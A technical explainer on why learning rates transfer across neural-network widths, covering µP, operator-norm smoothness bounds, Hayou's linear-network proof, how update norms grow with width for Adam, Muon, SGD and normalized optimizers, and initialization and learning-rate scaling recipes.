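µP satisfies the spectral condition at almost every value of η, the constant that the developer tunes. With η = 0.0001 or η = 0.01, hidden vectors change by an amount that does not depend on width, although the amounts differ greatly. Explaining transfer therefore requires some reason why the same η is best at every width.

Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, attributes to Yang and Hu the conjecture that µP's infinite-width limit reaches a lower training loss than the limit of any other scaling rule, and that the best hyperparameters converge for this reason. If the best η under µP instead shrank as 1/√n, then dividing all of µP's learning rates by √n would give another rule of the same type that trains better at large width, so µP would not be the best rule.

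This argument assumes that µP is the best rule, which has not been proved in general. It also rules out only a drift in the best learning rate that follows a power of the width, so the rate could still halve between widths 512 and 4096 before settling.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* proves a version of the claim that if a scaling rule's best hyperparameters converge with width, the rule is optimal. This does not show that an optimal rule's best hyperparameters always converge, and the paper assumes that they do for µP. Pethick and colleagues also warn, in their review of scaling methods, that transfer can occur even when some layers are not learning features.

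### Bounding the slope and curvature of the loss

Optimization theory offers a more direct link between norms and learning rates. Let G be the fastest rate at which the loss can fall per unit of movement in the chosen norm. Let L, the smoothness constant, be the most that this slope can change per unit of movement. A step of size η in the steepest direction then satisfies

new loss ≤ old loss − η·G + ½·L·η²

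The right-hand side is lowest at η = G/L, where it guarantees a decrease of G²/(2L). If G and L do not depend on width, neither does this step size.

In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, Xu, Li and Lu bound both quantities for a fully connected network of hidden width n with a single output number. They assume that the activation and loss functions have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. For hidden layers, they use the operator norm from the p-mean norm to the q-mean norm, which are averaged versions of the p-norm and the q-norm, with p at most q. They use the 1-to-q-mean norm for the input layer and the p-mean-to-infinity norm for the output layer. The norm for the whole network is the maximum of these layer norms and the largest bias.

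Their first theorem is that the loss is Lipschitz, so a weight change of norm c changes the loss by at most M·c, where M does not depend on width. They prove it by tracking how a change in one layer affects the output. The effect is at most the product of the size of that layer's input, the norm of its update, and the norms of all later matrices. The averaged norms meet the compatibility condition, so no factors of n appear between layers.

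The theorem requires all weights to stay within some fixed norm C, which Xu, Li and Lu justify by weight decay. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, and adds an update of norm at most η, then the norm can never exceed its starting value plus 1/λ.

The resulting constants can be very large. If C is 10 and the activation function has a slope of at most 1, the proof bounds the norm of the third hidden vector by 20³·10 = 80,000, whereas feature learning requires hidden vectors with an RMS near 1. This bound does not depend on width, but it is far too loose to predict how a real network behaves.

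### Where the factor of √n comes from

The second theorem concerns the smoothness constant, which directly limits the step size. It states that

L ≤ constant · n^max(0, 2/q − 1/p)

The paper's introduction gives half this exponent, but the proof supports the version above. For the RMS-to-RMS norm, p = q = 2 and the exponent is 2/2 − 1/2 = ½, so the bound grows as √n. For the RMS-to-infinity norm, q is infinite, so 2/q is zero and the expression is −½. The maximum is therefore 0, and the bound doesn't depend on width. The same is true of the 1-mean-to-infinity norm, which corresponds to sign updates such as Adam's first step.

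The factor comes from the activation function. Let u = ΔW·x be the change that an update makes to its inputs. Since u is linear in the weights, the curvature within a single layer comes from the nonlinearity, whose second-order effect on unit i is proportional to u_i². The norm of the update bounds the q-mean norm of u, but controlling the effect on the next layer requires a bound on the p-mean norm of the squares u_i².

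When both norms are RMS norms, a vector with an RMS of 1 can have squares with a much larger RMS. At width 1024, a vector u with one entry of 32 and zeros elsewhere has an RMS of 1, but its squares have an RMS of 32. At width 4096, the nonzero entry is 64 and the squares have an RMS of 64. A vector of ones also has an RMS of 1, but its squares have an RMS of 1 at any width. The factor of √n therefore comes from updates that concentrate their effect on one hidden unit. In general, a vector whose only nonzero entry is n^(1/q) has a q-mean norm of 1, and its square has a p-mean norm of n^(2/q − 1/p), which is the factor in the theorem. If the output norm is the infinity norm and u has norm 1, no entry of u or its square can exceed 1 in magnitude.

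Even a concentrated update produces the full factor only if the next layer's weights are concentrated on the same unit. Consider an output row with an RMS-to-infinity norm of 1 at width 1024. If the affected unit has the row's only nonzero weight, that weight is 1/32, and the second-order effect on the output is proportional to 1024/32 = 32. If the row's weight is spread evenly, each entry is 1/1024 and the effect is proportional to 1. The theorem gives the worst case but does not estimate how close ordinary training comes to it.

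If L grew as √n while G stayed the same, the best step for an optimizer based on the RMS-to-RMS norm, such as Muon, would halve each time the width quadrupled. Xu, Li and Lu note that one rule used in large-scale Muon training amounts to this kind of 1/√n scaling, whereas the spectral condition implies a step of constant norm. They suggest that the constant step suits early training and that the worst-case curvature matters more later. This is a hypothesis that the theorem does not establish.

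### How much the bounds show

The width-independent result for the RMS-to-infinity norm does not make it a better choice for hidden layers, because smoothness is always relative to a norm. The update that concentrates on one unit has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1 but an RMS-to-infinity norm of √n, so a step of size 1 in the RMS-to-infinity norm excludes it. The slope G, measured per unit of the same norm, is also smaller. The steps may therefore be more predictable across widths without reducing the loss any faster.

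The theorem also does not establish which norm suits a language model's output layer. It covers only networks with one output number, whose output matrix has a single row, and the RMS-to-RMS and RMS-to-infinity norms of a single-row matrix are equal. The infinity norm is a natural way to extend the proof to a full vocabulary.

A more basic problem is that both theorems give only upper limits, while the best step depends on the ratio G/L. Suppose that G is 0.5 at widths 512 and 2048, and that L is 1 at the smaller width and 0.25 at the larger. Both quantities stay within a width-independent limit of 1, yet G/L rises from 0.5 to 2. The limit on L does give a safe step at each width, since a step of G divided by that limit always reduces the loss, but the best step may be much larger.

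Upper bounds also cannot show whether a network learns features, because a network whose hidden vectors barely change satisfies them easily. Pethick and colleagues call the width-independent Lipschitz constant a non-asymptotic argument for transfer, meaning one that holds at finite widths. They add that such bounds cannot rule out the lazy regime, in which hidden vectors barely change.

Xu, Li and Lu argue that their theory extends beyond the spectral condition. Consider an n × n matrix with n^(−1/3) in every row of its first column and zeros elsewhere. Its 3-mean-to-infinity norm is 1, but its spectral norm is √n·n^(−1/3) = n^(1/6), which grows with width. They observed a stable best learning rate for an optimizer based on the 3-mean-to-infinity norm, and infer that transfer can occur outside the spectral condition.

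The inference is weaker than it looks, because the norm permits the example update but the optimizer may not produce it. If the gradient entries in each row have similar sizes, the optimizer's rule gives update entries of about 1/n. The update's Frobenius norm is then about 1, so its spectral norm is at most about 1, which satisfies the upper half of the spectral condition. Showing that transfer still works when the condition is violated would require measuring the spectral norms of the updates in those runs.

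### A proof for deep linear networks

Hayou calculates the best learning rate itself rather than using bounds. The network is linear, with D trained n × n matrices between a fixed random input matrix and a fixed random output vector V. Training uses full-batch gradient descent with squared error. Hayou defines transfer to mean that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as the width grows. The limit must be positive because a limit of zero would mean no training.

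With one training example, a target y and an input of RMS 1, the calculation is short. Updating one of the matrices changes the output f, to first order, by

−η·(f − y)·‖b‖₂²·‖a‖₂²

where a is the vector entering that matrix and b holds the derivatives of f with respect to the matrix's outputs. Under µP, the entries of a have size about 1, so ‖a‖₂² is about n. The entries of V have variance 1/n², which makes ‖b‖₂² about 1/n. The product is therefore about 1 at every width. The output before training approaches zero as the width grows, so each matrix moves it by about η·y and all D together move it by η·D·y. The loss after the step is

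½·(η·D·y − y)²

and its minimum is at η = 1/D. A wide network with three trained matrices has a best one-step learning rate of about 1/3, whatever its width. Changing two or more matrices at once also produces terms in η², η³ and so on, but these fade as the width grows, the η² term at least as fast as 1/√n.

With m examples, the limit becomes

η_∞ = (m/D) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖₂²

Here y is the vector of targets, and K is the m × m matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by the input dimension. The only condition is that Ky is not zero. The best learning rate at width n differs from this limit by at most order 1/√n, so quadrupling the width should at least halve the gap.

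The proof also covers standard parameterization, which in this setting differs from µP only in the output vector, whose entries have variance 1/n instead of 1/n². ‖b‖₂² is then about 1, and the product ‖a‖₂²·‖b‖₂² grows in proportion to n. Hayou proves that the best one-step learning rate therefore falls to zero as n grows, and in simulations it fell roughly as 1/n. Under the neural tangent parameterization, the best rate grows without limit.

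After more than one step, the calculation is much more complicated because the vectors a and b and the error all depend on η. The output is still a polynomial in η, but terms of high degree no longer vanish. At the second step, a term of degree 3D − 1 survives at infinite width. Hayou therefore relies on a general theorem from the Tensor Programs papers, under which every coefficient of the polynomial converges to a fixed number. The limiting loss falls as η increases from zero and eventually rises for large η, so its minimum is at a positive, finite value. If this minimum is unique, which remains an assumption, the best learning rate at finite width converges to it. The theorem does not give the speed of convergence beyond the first step.

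Simulations of linear networks at widths from 128 to 8192 matched the one-step prediction. The gap to the limit shrank at about 1/√n up to width 1024 and faster after that, for reasons Hayou could not explain. The best learning rate also stayed stable across widths in ReLU networks trained with Adam, which the theory does not cover. In a nine-layer ReLU network, the range of nearly optimal rates was broader after 100 steps than earlier in training, so finding the right order of magnitude was nearly enough. A broad range makes transfer easier but a small drift in the optimum harder to detect.

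A language model is far from this setting. It has nonlinear layers, random batches, an adaptive optimizer and usually a changing learning rate, and its developers care about loss on new text. The theorem also fixes the number of steps and lets the width go to infinity, whereas a real model may train for many more steps than it has hidden components. Still, the proof shows what the spectral argument leaves out. The learning rate transfers because the entire curve of loss against learning rate approaches a limit with one minimum. Updates of stable size make a useful limit possible, but they do not determine where its minimum lies.

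### Explanations based on measured curvature

Another line of work studies the curvature of the loss during training. For a loss of ½·c·x², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η·c. This shrinks x only if η is below 2/c, so higher curvature requires a smaller learning rate. In a network, c corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If that eigenvalue is the same at every width, the largest stable learning rate should be about the same.

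According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Noci and colleagues found in 2024 that the largest Hessian eigenvalues converge quickly with width under µP. They measured the curvature that training encounters, which avoids the weakness of a worst-case bound. However, according to the same paper, it is unclear how these eigenvalues are connected to the best learning rate.

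One difficulty is that the largest stable learning rate need not be the best one. Another is that full-batch gradient descent often increases the largest curvature until it is close to 2/η, a behavior known as the edge of stability. The learning rate η then helps determine the curvature, so two models trained at the same rate could show similar curvature even if their best rates differed.

### Convergence may be too slow to be useful

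The best learning rate can change with width even when update sizes are stable, and even a proof that it converges would not make a small proxy model reliable. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* gives a counterexample under µP, in which a two-layer ReLU network trained with Adam learns a function that depends on only a few directions in its random Gaussian input. The best learning rate is stable across several smaller widths but shifts abruptly at width 8192, so even tuning at several of those smaller widths would select a rate that is clearly poor for wider models.

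The paper makes the requirement precise by comparing how fast the best loss and the best learning rate converge as width grows. Suppose that at width n the best loss differs from its infinite-width value by about n^(−α), and the best learning rate differs from its limit by about n^(−β). Near the bottom of a U-shaped curve, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in the learning rate, so copying the rate from a proxy of width n adds about n^(−2β) to the loss. For large computing budgets, transfer gives a better result than tuning directly with the same budget only if β is greater than α/2. For example, if the loss converges as 1/n, the best learning rate must converge faster than 1/√n.

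Convergence of the loss alone guarantees only the borderline case, provided the limiting curve has a properly curved minimum. Hayou's theorem shows that a limit exists, but the paper argues that this does not establish that transfer saves computation.

The paper's own explanation for why transfer usually works well starts by splitting each layer's update into the few directions that reduce the loss most and the many that remain. In Llama-style transformers trained at several widths under µP, the leading directions accounted for most of the reduction, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. If the leading directions largely determine the best learning rate, tuning a narrow proxy model can find it, even though that model's final loss is worse.

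This is a conjecture, though measurements with Adam and SGD support it. With Muon, however, the reduction in loss is less concentrated and spreads over many directions. The explanation therefore gives less reason to expect reliable transfer with Muon, even though its updates have a fixed spectral norm by design.

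## How fast each optimizer's update grows with width

The arguments for hyperparameter transfer assume that update norms stay constant as the width n grows, but most optimizers do not produce such updates by default. We can see how far each optimizer departs from this by fixing the learning rate η, widening the model, and measuring each layer's update in the norm that suits the layer: 1-to-RMS for the embedding, RMS-to-RMS for hidden matrices, and RMS-to-infinity for the output. If a layer's update norm grows in proportion to n, its learning rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep the norm constant.

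The numbers below use η = 0.001, widths of 1,024 and 4,096, and a vocabulary of V = 128,256. Hidden matrices are n × n.

### Sign updates, the idealized form of Adam

Every entry of Adam's first update is +η or −η. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* makes this true at every step by removing Adam's running averages and the small constant ε in its denominator.

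The embedding update's 1-to-RMS norm is η at any width. The output layer update's RMS-to-infinity norm is exactly ηn, whatever the signs of its entries. With η = 0.001, that is 1.024 at width 1,024 and 4.096 at width 4,096.

The sign pattern determines how many logits move together. If all rows have the same signs, an input that matches them moves every logit by 1.024 at width 1,024. If the signs are random, an input that matches one row moves that row's logit by 1.024 and each of the others by about η√n = 0.032.

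For a hidden matrix, the RMS-to-RMS norm equals the spectral norm, which depends on the signs of the update's entries. The Frobenius norm of the update is always ηn. If the signs form a rank-one pattern, the spectral norm is also ηn, or 1.024 and 4.096 at the two widths. If they are random, it is about 2η√n, or 0.064 and 0.128. The smallest possible value is η√n, which requires all the rows to be perpendicular. Quadrupling the width multiplies the norm by four for rank-one signs and by two for random signs, so keeping the norm constant requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n or 1/√n, respectively.

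The same two rules appear in work that does not use operator norms. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) calculated the largest stable learning rate for each layer under two alternative assumptions. With full alignment, weights and updates line up with the vectors they multiply, so sums over the width n grow as n, while with no alignment the terms mostly cancel and the sums grow as √n. For Adam under standard parameterization, the hidden layers' rate scales as 1/n with full alignment and 1/√n with none, and the embedding's rate does not depend on width.

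Their rates for the output layer are also 1/n and 1/√n, although the RMS-to-infinity norm of a sign update grows as n regardless of the signs. Both results can hold because the norm is a maximum over all inputs. If the model's hidden vectors never line up with any row of the update, the logits move much less than the norm allows, and a larger learning rate would be stable.

### How much structure an update needs

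A simple model shows what happens between the two extremes. Suppose that each sign in an n × n update agrees with a fixed rank-one pattern with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and disagrees otherwise. With ρ = 0 the signs are random, and with ρ = 1 the update has rank one. For large n, a standard result on random matrices gives a spectral norm of about

η·(ρn + (1 − ρ²)/ρ) if ρ is greater than about 1/√n

2η√n otherwise

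With ρ = 0.1, only 55% of the signs agree with the pattern, but the norm still grows by a factor of 3.7, from about 0.112 at width 1,024 to about 0.420 at width 4,096. A slight but consistent agreement is enough to make the norm grow almost in proportion to n.

With ρ = 0.02, 51% of the signs agree. The norm is then 0.064 at width 1,024 and 0.132 at width 4,096, almost the same as for random signs, but at width 65,536 it would be about 1.36, compared with 0.51 for random signs. A developer who measured only the two smaller widths would conclude that the norm grows as √n, and a rule based on that would make the steps too large in a much wider model.

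In this model, the ratio of the update's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm approaches 1/ρ. Yang and colleagues proved that this ratio stays bounded as width increases, so the signs cannot be purely random in the limit. However, ρ could still be so small that the spectral norm starts to grow in proportion to n only beyond practical widths.

*The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice* (Chickering, 2025) recommends avoiding this difficulty by treating an update as a matrix of independent random entries, though it acknowledges that this assumption is false. It gives the spectral norm of an m × n matrix as σ(√m + √n) for entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, or about μ√(mn) for entries with a nonzero mean μ. For Adam it uses √(mn), which leads to the 1/n rule. This step requires a nonzero mean or a rank-one pattern like the one above, which is equivalent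 because flipping the signs of some rows and columns doesn't change the spectral norm. With mean zero, the same method would give 1/√n.

Real Adam updates also differ from pure sign updates. When a gradient entry keeps changing sign between steps, its running average is small compared with its typical size, so the weight moves by less than η. If the RMS entry of the update is 0.3η at both widths, every norm is 0.3 times the value above, and the norms grow with width at the same rate.

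The constant ε can change how fast Adam's update grows with width. Ignoring the running averages, Adam moves a weight by η·|g|/(|g| + ε), where g is the gradient entry. Under µP, gradient entries in hidden layers shrink as 1/n. If g is 10⁻⁸ at width 1,024 and ε is also 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 0.5η. At width 4,096, g is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the weight moves by 0.2η. The operator norm of a rank-one update would then grow by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Chickering reports that setting ε below about 10⁻¹⁰ avoids the problem in small experiments, but warns that gradients can shift during large runs.

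### Orthogonalized updates: Muon

Because Muon discards the gradient's stretch factors, its update to a square hidden matrix has an RMS-to-RMS norm of η at every width. In practice Muon uses an iterative approximation, so the norm is only close to η.

The output matrix is more complicated because it has V rows and only n columns. If the gradient has full rank, the orthogonalized matrix has n perpendicular columns of length 1, so its RMS-to-RMS norm is √(n/V). Multiplying the matrix by √(V/n) raises this norm to 1 but does not determine the RMS-to-infinity norm, which is √n times the length of the longest row.

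Before scaling, the squared lengths of the V rows add up to n, the number of columns. The longest row therefore has a length of at least √(n/V). It cannot be longer than 1, because the spectral norm is 1. Multiplying by √(V/n) changes this range to between 1 and √(V/n), so

√n ≤ RMS-to-infinity norm ≤ √V

At width 1,024, the norm is between 32 and 358, and at width 4,096 it is between 64 and 358. With η = 0.001, the largest possible change in a logit is between 0.032 and 0.358 in the narrower model and between 0.064 and 0.358 in the wider one.

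The norm is at the lower end only if all rows have the same length, which spreads the update evenly over the vocabulary. It reaches the upper end if some input changes only one logit, for example when one token's row in the gradient is perpendicular to every other row. When the width quadruples, the RMS-to-infinity norm doubles if the update is even at both widths, but stays at 358 if some input changes only one logit at both. Fixing the RMS-to-RMS norm therefore does not determine where in this range the growth of the largest logit change falls.

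Orthogonalization suits the embedding even less. The embedding matrix has n rows and V columns, and no column of its orthogonalized update is longer than 1. Each step can therefore change a token's vector by an RMS of at most η/√n, a bound that halves when the width quadruples. Practitioners usually apply Muon only to hidden matrices and train the embedding and output layers with Adam.

### Plain gradient descent

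SGD does not rescale the gradient, so its updates depend on how large the gradient is. For one training example, the update is −η·g·hᵀ, where h is the layer's input and g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The norms of this rank-one matrix follow directly from the two vectors:

RMS-to-RMS norm = η · fan-in · ‖g‖_RMS · ‖h‖_RMS

RMS-to-infinity norm = η · fan-in · ‖g‖_∞ · ‖h‖_RMS

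For the embedding, whose input is one-hot, the update's 1-to-RMS norm is η·‖g‖_RMS. Hidden vectors have an RMS of about 1, so we only need to find g.

At the start of training, the largest entry of g at the output layer has magnitude close to 1, so the RMS-to-infinity norm is about ηn, as for a sign update. Averaging over a batch shrinks each token's row according to how often that token is the correct answer, but this factor does not depend on width.

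Backpropagation then multiplies g by the transpose of the output matrix. Since one entry of g is near −1 and the others are near zero, the result is roughly the correct token's row of output weights with its sign reversed. The size of the gradient in the lower layers therefore depends on the initialization of the output layer:

- Standard parameterization gives the output weights a size of about 1/√n. The update to a hidden matrix then has an RMS-to-RMS norm of about η·n·(1/√n) = η√n, or 0.032 and 0.064.
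- µP gives them a size of about 1/n, so the same norm is about η at both widths.

Random hidden matrices roughly preserve the RMS of g as it passes down through them. The embedding update therefore has a 1-to-RMS norm of about η/√n under standard parameterization and η/n under µP. Everett and Chickering give gradient sizes consistent with these norms for both schemes. Adam's normalization removes the embedding update's dependence on other layers.

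Yang and colleagues derive the µP result from the size of the change in the loss, without following the gradient through the network. An update that satisfies the spectral condition has a spectral norm of √(fan-out/fan-in) and should change the loss by Θ(1). To first order, this change is the entrywise inner product of the update and the gradient. The two matrices are parallel and have low rank, so their inner product is comparable to the product of their spectral norms. The gradient must therefore have a spectral norm of about √(fan-in/fan-out), and an SGD update has an RMS-to-RMS norm of about η·fan-in/fan-out. With the vocabulary size held constant, this norm is proportional to 1/n for the embedding and n for the output layer, and it doesn't change with width for hidden matrices.

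### Row- and column-normalized updates

An optimizer can also set a norm directly. Row normalization divides each row of the gradient by its Euclidean length, and column normalization does the same for each column. These operations fix a norm built from Euclidean lengths, so converting to the RMS versions introduces a factor of the width. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* gives the general conversion from a p-to-q operator norm to its averaged version:

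averaged norm = (fan-in^(1/p) / fan-out^(1/q)) · plain norm

A row-normalized update to the output layer has p = 2 and q infinite. Its RMS-to-infinity norm is η√n, or 0.032 and 0.064 at the two widths. If the optimizer also divides the update by √fan-in, the norm is exactly η. For an embedding, the input is measured in the ordinary 1-norm, and a column-normalized update has a 1-to-RMS norm of η/√n. Multiplying the update by √fan-out makes this norm η.

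These guarantees apply only to the norm that the optimizer sets. Suppose a row-normalized update to an n × n hidden matrix has an RMS-to-infinity norm of η. Its RMS-to-RMS norm is η if its rows are parallel, but only η/√n if they are perpendicular. At width 4,096 with η = 0.001, the RMS-to-RMS norm could therefore be anywhere from about 0.000016 to 0.001.

In the same paper's experiments, sign updates and column normalization both worked well for the embedding, while row normalization did poorly, as the argument from one-hot inputs suggests. Xie and colleagues, however, reported in their footnote that column normalization hurt.

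### The growth rates side by side

The table lists these results for η = 0.001. The Muon row for the output layer includes the factor √(V/n), and the normalized updates include their width factors.

| Update | Layer and norm | Size at fixed η | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Embedding, 1-to-RMS | η | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sign, random pattern | Hidden, RMS-to-RMS | about 2η√n | 0.064 | 0.128 |
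| Sign, rank-one pattern | Hidden, RMS-to-RMS | ηn | 1.024 | 4.096 |
| Sign | Output, RMS-to-infinity | ηn | 1.024 | 4.096 |
| Muon | Hidden, RMS-to-RMS | η | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Muon | Output, RMS-to-infinity | η√n to η√V | 0.032 to 0.358 | 0.064 to 0.358 |
| SGD, standard initialization | Embedding, 1-to-RMS | about η/√n | 0.000031 | 0.000016 |
| SGD, standard initialization | Hidden, RMS-to-RMS | about η√n | 0.032 | 0.064 |
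| SGD, µP initialization | Embedding, 1-to-RMS | about η/n | 0.00000098 | 0.00000024 |
| SGD, µP initialization | Hidden, RMS-to-RMS | about η | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SGD, either initialization | Output, RMS-to-infinity | about ηn | 1.024 | 4.096 |
| Column-normalized | Embedding, 1-to-RMS | η | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Row-normalized | Output, RMS-to-infinity | η | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only the change between the last two columns applies in practice. A developer would not use the same η for Adam, Muon and SGD, so the table does not show that one optimizer takes larger steps than another.

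### Extending the calculation to other optimizers

Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026), in *Extending μP*, turned this kind of calculation into a general recipe and applied it to six optimizers. They write the update as

ΔW = −η · fan-out^(−c₁) · fan-in^(−c₂) · Ψ

where Ψ is whatever the optimizer computes from the gradients. They then work out the spectral norm of Ψ and choose c₁ and c₂ so that the update satisfies the spectral condition. The derivation covers one training step of a linear network on a single example. The table gives the resulting learning-rate multipliers for a model of width n.

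| Optimizer | Embedding | Hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ADOPT, Sophia | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| LAMB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo | √n | 1 | 1/√n |
| Muon, with √(fan-out/fan-in) built in | not derived | 1 | not derived |

For AdamW, the derivation reduces the update to signs. With one example, the gradient has rank one, and so does the matrix of its signs. The spectral norm of Ψ is then √(fan-out·fan-in), so c₂ = 1. The assumption of a single training example therefore puts the update at the rank-one end of the range for sign updates. ADOPT changes the order in which Adam updates its two running averages, which does not affect the size of the step.

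Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of the curvature and then clips each entry to the range [-1, 1]. If every entry is clipped, the result is a sign update. Sophia's developers recommend settings that leave 10% to 50% of entries unclipped, so the calculation for sign updates gives only an upper bound on the norm. The 1/n rule still follows if the share of unclipped entries and their typical size do not change with width.

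Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from the gradients so far. On the first step, if the gradient has rank one and spectral norm s, each matrix contributes a factor of s^(−1/2) along the gradient's only direction. The update's spectral norm is therefore s · s^(−1/2) · s^(−1/2) = 1, and the update is the same as Muon's. But Shampoo accumulates gradients without decay, so its later steps generally become smaller, which this one-step calculation leaves out.

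The derivation uses Yang and colleagues' assumptions about cancellation, activation functions and a batch size that stays fixed as the model widens. Gupta and colleagues call the fixed batch size a limitation, since larger models usually benefit from larger batches. They suggest tuning the proxy at one batch size and, if the larger model uses a bigger batch, raising its learning rate in proportion to the batch size or its square root. Neither adjustment follows from the spectral condition, and a larger batch can change the structure of the updates.

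They also derive rules for Adam's other constants, with ε proportional to 1/fan-out and the weight-decay strength proportional to fan-in. The rule for ε matches the example above, in which hidden gradients shrank as 1/n.

### The problem with the LAMB result

LAMB rescales each layer's Adam update so that its Frobenius norm is a fixed fraction of the Frobenius norm of the weights. Gupta and colleagues conclude that LAMB's learning rate needs no adjustment for width, but they assume that the Frobenius and spectral norms of the weights are equal. This is true for a rank-one matrix but not for random initial weights, whose Frobenius norm is about √n/2 times their spectral norm.

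LAMB is therefore open to the objection that Yang and colleagues raised against Frobenius-based step sizes. If its update to a hidden matrix has rank one, as the AdamW derivation assumes, the update's spectral norm is η√n, or 0.032 and 0.064 at the two widths. The norm stays constant across widths only if the update is spread over a number of directions proportional to n.

Adafactor, like LAMB, multiplies a normalized update by the size of the weights. Everett and colleagues found that its stable learning rate for hidden layers scales as 1/√n with full alignment and is constant in width with no alignment. The derivation of a constant rate for LAMB therefore assumes a rank-one update in one step but also relies on a result that holds only for an unstructured update.

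### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested their rules on two kinds of language model at widths from 128 to 2,048. They trained NanoGPT, a small open-source transformer, on the works of Shakespeare with a vocabulary of 65 characters. They also trained a 16-layer model with the Llama 2 architecture, a vocabulary of 32,000 and up to 1.38 billion parameters on Wikitext for 1,026 steps. They divided by the full fan-in, without a base width, so a nominal AdamW learning rate of 0.3 is about 0.00015 in the hidden layers at width 2,048.

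On the Llama 2 models, the results support the 1/n rule. The best nominal rate was 0.1 at all five widths for Sophia and 0.3 at all five for ADOPT. For AdamW it was 0.3 at three widths and 0.5, the largest value tried, at the other two. If the correct rule were 1/√n, the best nominal rate should have risen fourfold between the narrowest and the widest model. For Sophia, that would be a rise from 0.1 to 0.4, but at width 2,048 a rate of 0.3 gave a validation loss of 5.72, compared with 3.63 at 0.1. Because the rule scales the hidden and output layers together, the test cannot show whether each needs 1/n scaling separately.

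The NanoGPT runs are less informative because most of the learning rates tried were ten times apart, which could hide a fourfold drift in the best rate. AdamW did best at 0.2 at four of the five widths, but 0.2 was the highest rate tried, and the loss at 0.02 was within 0.08 of the loss at 0.2 at every width. The best rate for ADOPT rose from 0.02 to 0.07 between widths 128 and 256 and then stayed there.

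LAMB gave mixed results. Its best learning rate on NanoGPT fell from 0.02 to 0.002 between widths 128 and 256 and then held steady. On the Llama 2 models it was 0.01 at every width, although a rank-one update would require it to decline. But the Llama 2 models trained badly with LAMB. Their best loss was 5.59 at width 128 and 6.01 at width 2,048, where AdamW reached 3.75.

For Shampoo, the best learning rate was 0.005 at every width except 512, where it was 0.009, but the best loss rose from 2.63 at width 128 to 3.36 at width 2,048. Copying the small model's rate to a large model would therefore have been a good choice among the rates tested, but the large model would still have been worse than the small one. For Muon, Gupta and colleagues' plots for the Llama 2 models show that the best learning rate transfers across widths and the training loss falls as the models widen.

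## Setting initialization and learning rates for a wider model

A developer who knows how fast each layer's update grows with width can cancel that growth when widening a model. The first step is to set the initial weights, because every update adds to them. The developer can then either keep Adam and give each type of layer its own width-dependent learning rate, or switch to an optimizer that normalizes each update in the layer's own norm, so that one learning rate produces the same update norm at every width.

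### Initial weights

Each layer's initial weights should have the same size at every width, measured in the norm that suits the layer.

If the embedding's entries are drawn independently with standard deviation σ, each column has an RMS of about σ, so the 1-to-RMS norm is also about σ. Any σ works if it doesn't change with width. µP's variance of 1/fan-in doesn't depend on width, because the embedding's fan-in is the vocabulary size. But with 50,304 tokens, this variance gives a standard deviation of only 0.0045, so developers often prefer a larger constant.

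For a hidden matrix with random entries, the spectral norm formula gives

RMS-to-RMS norm ≈ σ·√fan-in·(1 + √(fan-in/fan-out))

With σ = 1/√fan-in, the norm depends only on the shape of the matrix. It is 2 for a square matrix. A transformer's feed-forward block usually widens each hidden vector fourfold and then narrows it again, so its two matrices have norms of 1.5 and 3. Initializing with a semi-orthogonal matrix multiplied by √(fan-out/fan-in) gives a norm of exactly 1.

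At width n, the output layer's RMS-to-infinity norm is n times the largest row RMS, or about nσ when the entries are initialized with standard deviation σ. Standard parameterization sets σ = 1/√n, which gives a norm of √n, which is 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. Keeping the norm constant across widths requires entries of size about 1/n.

Entries this small may look like a mistake, because the standard choice already gives logits of size about 1 at every width. But that holds only while the hidden vector is unrelated to the output weights. To raise the logit of the correct token, training moves the hidden vector along that token's row of the output matrix. If the hidden vector moves by an RMS of c in this direction, then

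change in logit = (length of row)·(length of movement) ≈ (σ√n)·(c√n) = cσn

With c = 0.1 and σ = 1/√n, the logit changes by 1.6 at width 256 and by 6.4 at width 4,096. With σ = 1/n, it changes by 0.1 at both widths.

Small output weights make the initial logits shrink as 1/√n, so a wide model starts with nearly uniform predictions. This does no harm, and according to *Tensor Programs V*, developers can even set the output weights to zero without affecting performance. If the output weights are zero, the layers below receive no gradient on the first step, so an optimizer that divides by the length of the gradient needs a small constant in the denominator.

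### Keeping Adam and rescaling its learning rates

µP's rules for Adam are easiest to apply relative to a base width n₀, at which the model is identical to one under standard parameterization. Let r = n/n₀ be the width ratio. The developer then makes these changes:

- Set the variance of the initial output weights to 1/(n·r) instead of 1/n.
- Use a learning rate of η/r for hidden matrices and the output matrix.
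- Keep η for embeddings, biases and the gains in normalization layers.

If the base width equals the proxy's width, every r on the proxy is 1, so a developer who has already tuned the proxy under standard parameterization can keep those results.

The pattern is different for SGD, whose embedding updates shrink with width under µP. In the base-width form, SGD uses learning rates of η·r for the input layer and biases, η for hidden matrices, and η/r for the output matrix.

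Applying only part of the recipe is a common mistake. *Tensor Programs V* warns that rescaling only the learning rate is not enough for even the learning rate to transfer, because the initialization and any multipliers inside the model must also scale correctly. Momentum, Adam's averaging constants and the shape of the learning-rate schedule carry over unchanged. Dropout and weight decay do not carry over reliably, because the right amount of regularization depends on both model size and dataset size.

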